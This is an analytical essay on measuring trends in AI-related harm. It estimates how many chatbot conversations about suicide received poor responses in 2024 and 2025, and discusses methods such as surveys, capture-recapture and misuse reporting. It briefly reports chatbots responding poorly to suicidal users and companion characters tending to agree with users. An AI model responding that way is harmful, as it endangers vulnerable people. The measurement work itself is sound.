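1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025. They filled in the months between with straight lines.
2. About 18% of those users were American. Dividing by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots gave the number of Americans using any chatbot each week, which rose from 34 million to 243 million.
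3. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to everyone.
4. They took the share of poor responses to be 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as OpenAI replaced its default model.

For January 2024, 0.15% of 34 million is 51,000 conversations a week, or about 220,000 in the month, of which about 130,000 would have received a poor response. Adding up the months gives the yearly figures:

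| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a poor response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a poor response | 60% | 33% |

The first and third rows measure different things, so dividing one by the other would not show what share of deaths AIM misses. AIM's cases are mostly suicides and physical self-harm that reached the news, while the estimate counts what chatbots wrote, whether or not anyone was hurt afterwards.

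Poor responses rose by about two-thirds while conversations tripled, so Mengesha and colleagues classified the trend as mitigating, though with only moderate confidence. They simulated many possible combinations of harm and exposure, allowing the harm figures to be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. Harm per conversation fell in about 82% of the simulations and rose in about 14%. They treated only the difference, about 68 percentage points, as classifiable. The final weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 9.8% for escalating and 31.6% for unclassifiable.

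The yearly totals also hide what happened within 2025. Reworking the estimate by month gives roughly 640,000 poor responses in July and about 130,000 in December. The December figure is the same as in January 2024, even though there were seven times as many conversations. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a rise and fall within one period. Someone who read only that the total had grown from 2.4 million to 4 million would probably assume that poor responses were still increasing.

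### What the estimate assumes

The largest assumption is that OpenAI's figures hold for other companies' chatbots. Character.AI had 45 million monthly users in 2025, many of them teenagers, and its characters tend to agree with users, so its rates could be much worse. ChatGPT's share of users was falling, so errors in this assumption affect the 2025 figure more.

The poor-response rates are even less reliable. They come from tests on difficult conversations, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that the company chose cases that were likely to produce bad answers. The rates therefore do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI also counts any response that falls short of its guidelines, not only those that fail to discourage self-harm. Clinicians who graded responses about mental health agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

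If the tests exaggerate the problem equally in both years, the trend still holds. For example, if the real rates were a tenth as high, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, and the share would still fall by 44%. OpenAI separately estimated from real traffic that responses breaking its guidelines on self-harm fell by 65%, which also supports the direction of the trend, although the company is reporting on its own product.

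The totals also assume that the 0.15% rate from October 2025 held in early 2024, when people may have been less willing to confide in a chatbot, and that each user had one relevant conversation a week. Errors in these assumptions would have little effect on the share of poor responses, because they would affect the harm and exposure figures in the same way.

The 0.15% figure is hard to measure because such conversations are rare. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, false alarms would account for a third of that figure. The company expects its estimates to change as its methods improve, and warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. An analyst who repeats the exercise for 2026 could mistake the effect of a new detection method for a change in users' behaviour.

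The estimate is still much more informative than AIM's one case and three cases. But it depends on a single company's decision to publish.

### Where the procedure gives up

The procedure works best for direct harms with good records. American companies reported 537 autonomous vehicle crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, and the weight for mitigating was 91%.

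For AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, neither estimate was good enough. In Verizon's data, breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attributed the fall to noise, partly because the organisations that supply Verizon's data change every year. Exposure would be the number of attempted attacks, but attackers conceal their attempts and firms seldom report the ones that fail.

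Mengesha and colleagues also could not classify the trend in deepfake investment scams. American complaints about investment fraud of all kinds rose about 1.5-fold between 2024 and 2025, but nobody knows how many people the scammers approached. The incident database did not provide a precise minimum either, because the 21 matching AIID incidents from 2025 could represent from 23 to 970,166 victims. The researchers suspect that attempts grew faster than losses, which would make the trend mitigating, but they declined to classify it based on a guess.

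Wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches were also unclassifiable, even though the software is used by police rather than by criminals hiding their activity. The latest data on how many local forces use it come from a sample of 268 cities and end in 2020. In this case, better records could solve the problem, because police departments could count their searches.

Four other kinds of data could help with enabling harms:

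| Source | What it could add | Who would have to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of the public | Unreported victims and failed attempts | Statistical agencies and researchers |
| Capture-recapture | An estimate of the cases missing from every list | Banks, police and others willing to match their records |
| AI companies' misuse reports | What criminals asked for before the crime | Model developers and companies that host models |
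| AI questions on existing forms | AI's share of a crime that authorities already count | Police, breach regulators and investigators |

### Asking the public

A survey can reach victims who never told anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, cites a ten-country survey in which 2.2% of respondents said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. In a country with 50 million adults, that rate would mean 1.1 million victims. No incident database could include a write-up of every case, and the review notes that embarrassment and fear of further harm keep victims from reporting.

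A survey avoids the later of the six filters between a harm and a database, such as disclosure and capture, but respondents still have to notice the harm and connect it to AI. Even a few mistakes can distort the estimate when the harm is rare. If one respondent in 100 wrongly believed that such images existed, these errors would account for nearly half of the 2.2%. For fraud, it would be safer to ask whether a caller who sounded like a relative had turned out to be an impostor. Victims could answer without judging whether AI was involved, though their answers would not prove that the voice was cloned.

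Surveys can also count failed attempts, which complaint records mostly leave out. *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants* (2026) reports a small survey, mainly of Nigerian professionals living abroad, in which nearly a quarter of respondents said they had been the target of an AI-enabled scam attempt in the previous year. The sample is too unusual to represent the general public, but the question is worth asking more widely. Suppose a survey of 10,000 people finds 1,000 targets and 20 victims one year, then 3,000 targets and 45 victims the next. The number of people targeted has tripled, while the share of them who became victims has fallen from 2% to 1.5%. Subject to sampling error, an analyst could then classify the trend, which Mengesha and colleagues could not do.

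Such surveys need to be large. If 1% of the population are victims, a random sample of 1,000 people will contain about ten victims, and the margin of error will be 0.6 percentage points. With 10,000 people, the margin shrinks to 0.2 points.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 first-hand and second-hand accounts, all from people who knew of a harm. Its questionnaire asked which chatbot the person had used, whether they had said it was conscious, and how their behaviour had changed. Second-hand accounts are valuable here because someone with a delusion may not recognise it. The reports cannot show how common such delusions are, because the study had no sample of unharmed users for comparison.

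Researchers can also check surveys against other sources. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) combined victim surveys with FBI complaints, AIID's records, a watchdog's monitoring of child abuse imagery and documented cases. It concluded that intimate images made without consent harm more people than any other kind of deepfake. The paper says its sources can establish only the approximate size of each category. That limit is sensible because the sources variously count victims, complaints, images or incidents.

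### Estimating the unseen from two lists

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many cases are missing from every list. Biologists use it to count fish by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. With two lists of cases, the formula is

total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both lists

Suppose a region's banks know of 200 frauds that used cloned voices, the police know of 150, and 30 are on both lists. The police have found 30 of the banks' 200 cases, or 15%. If they find 15% of all such frauds, their 150 cases imply a total of 1,000. The two lists contain 320 different frauds, so 680 would be on neither.

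*Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) used this method to estimate how many people American police killed in 2015. It compared official death certificates with a list the Guardian had compiled from news reports. The comparison found 599 deaths only on the Guardian's list, 36 only in the certificates, and 487 in both. The number missing from both was therefore about 599 × 36 / 487, or 44. The Guardian's list included 93% of the estimated total and the certificates identified 45%, so a list based on news can be very good when nearly every case makes the news.

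*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out the method's conditions. Researchers must match cases correctly, every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and no cases may enter or leave the population during the count. The lists must also be independent, meaning that being on one does not change a case's chance of being on the other.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If the banks in the example told their customers to call the police, the overlap might rise from 30 to 60, and the estimate would fall to 500 even though the true total was still 1,000. If customers who got a refund didn't report to the police, the overlap might fall to 15, and the estimate would rise to 2,000.

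AIID and AIM are poorly suited to be the two lists because they rely on the same journalism and so are far from independent. *When AI Fails, What's Next* (2026) took 9,705 entries from AIID, AIM and AIAAIC and could represent every one of them with a news article. Using AIID and AIM would save some work, though, because *Whose Risks Count?* has already done much of the matching by merging the same three databases into 9,001 incidents.

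Suppose there are 10,000 frauds and newspapers report 200 of them. AIID picks up 100, AIM picks up 120, and 60 are in both. The formula gives 100 × 120 / 60 = 200, which is the correct number of frauds in the news but leaves out the other 9,800. Feldman and colleagues note that several news-based lists of police killings contained nearly the same cases, so comparing those lists with one another would have suggested that hardly any killings were missing.

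A better pair would be an incident database and a source that does not depend on the press, such as bank records. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because researchers need a third to check whether the first two are independent. For fraud, the third could be a survey whose respondents agree to let researchers look for their cases in the other records. Matching would be difficult, since AIID entries often don't name the victim and a single entry may cover thousands of victims. No combination of lists can reveal people who never realise they have lost money.

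### What AI companies could report

AI companies can see some misuse that victims cannot. Verizon's report includes a year of Anthropic data on 793 malicious actors, the most active of whom sought help with 40 to 50 attack techniques. The data show which steps of an attack people use AI for, but not how many attacks succeeded or how many malicious users Anthropic missed.

A count of banned accounts has the same weakness as a count of incidents. If a company bans 500 accounts for fraud one year and 1,000 the next, fraud may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators. Suppose the company also checks a random sample of 100,000 accounts each year and finds 20 fraudulent accounts in the first year and 22 in the second. The sample suggests that fraud has hardly changed and that detection has improved. A useful report would therefore list notable cases, give the results of a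 random check, and describe any change in how the company looks for misuse.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examines why such monitoring is rare, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Misuse comes under security, and diffuse harm would come under large-scale impacts. But the report covers only measurements of AI systems and the components around them. It leaves out social indicators and economic trends, where much diffuse harm would show up.

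Workshop participants complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that many do not check whether users break their terms of service. Privacy is another obstacle because the logs that reveal misuse also contain other people's conversations. Anthropic's Clio tool finds patterns across many conversations, but Rao and colleagues point out that it cannot definitively determine what a user intends. For example, a romance scammer's request for an affectionate message looks much like a lonely person's.

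A developer also cannot monitor a model that people run on their own computers. Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that host open models and build products from them. They also propose infrastructure that would make reporting cheaper. These measures would still miss a criminal who downloads a model and runs it privately.

Existing disclosure rules are unlikely to fill the gap. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in *Whose Risks Count?*. In 42% of the incidents involving fraud and manipulation, the company did not mention that type of risk to investors before or after the incident.

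### Adding AI to the forms that already exist

Authorities already count frauds and data breaches, so adding questions about AI to the same forms may be the cheapest improvement. The FBI now counts complaints that mention AI, but Japan's published breach figures have no such category. Authorities could ask whether there is evidence that someone used AI, what the evidence is and which step the AI performed, and accept "unknown" as an answer. Because the forms also cover crimes without AI, analysts could see whether the total is rising or criminals are only changing tools.

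The answers would be unreliable at first, since victims often cannot tell. Investigators could correct for this by examining a random sample closely. Suppose police receive 20,000 fraud reports and victims tick "AI" on 1,000 of them. Experts examine random samples of both groups and find AI in 60% of the ticked cases and 10% of the others. The estimated total is

1,000 × 60% + 19,000 × 10% = 2,500

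The true share would then be about 12.5%, compared with the 5% that victims suspected. Most of the AI-enabled frauds would be among the reports that never mentioned AI. The correction works only if enough evidence survives, and few people record their phone calls. Investigators would be more likely to find enough evidence of breaches, because the attackers' traces may remain on the victim's network.

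Schools could do something similar for a diffuse harm such as a decline in pupils' writing. If schools asked pupils about their chatbot use at each writing test, researchers could follow the same pupils for years and compare those whose use grew with those whose use did not. Some pupils would lie, and those who turn to chatbots may already be struggling, so the comparison would not prove that chatbots caused a decline. A school that introduced chatbots to randomly chosen classes first would provide much stronger evidence.
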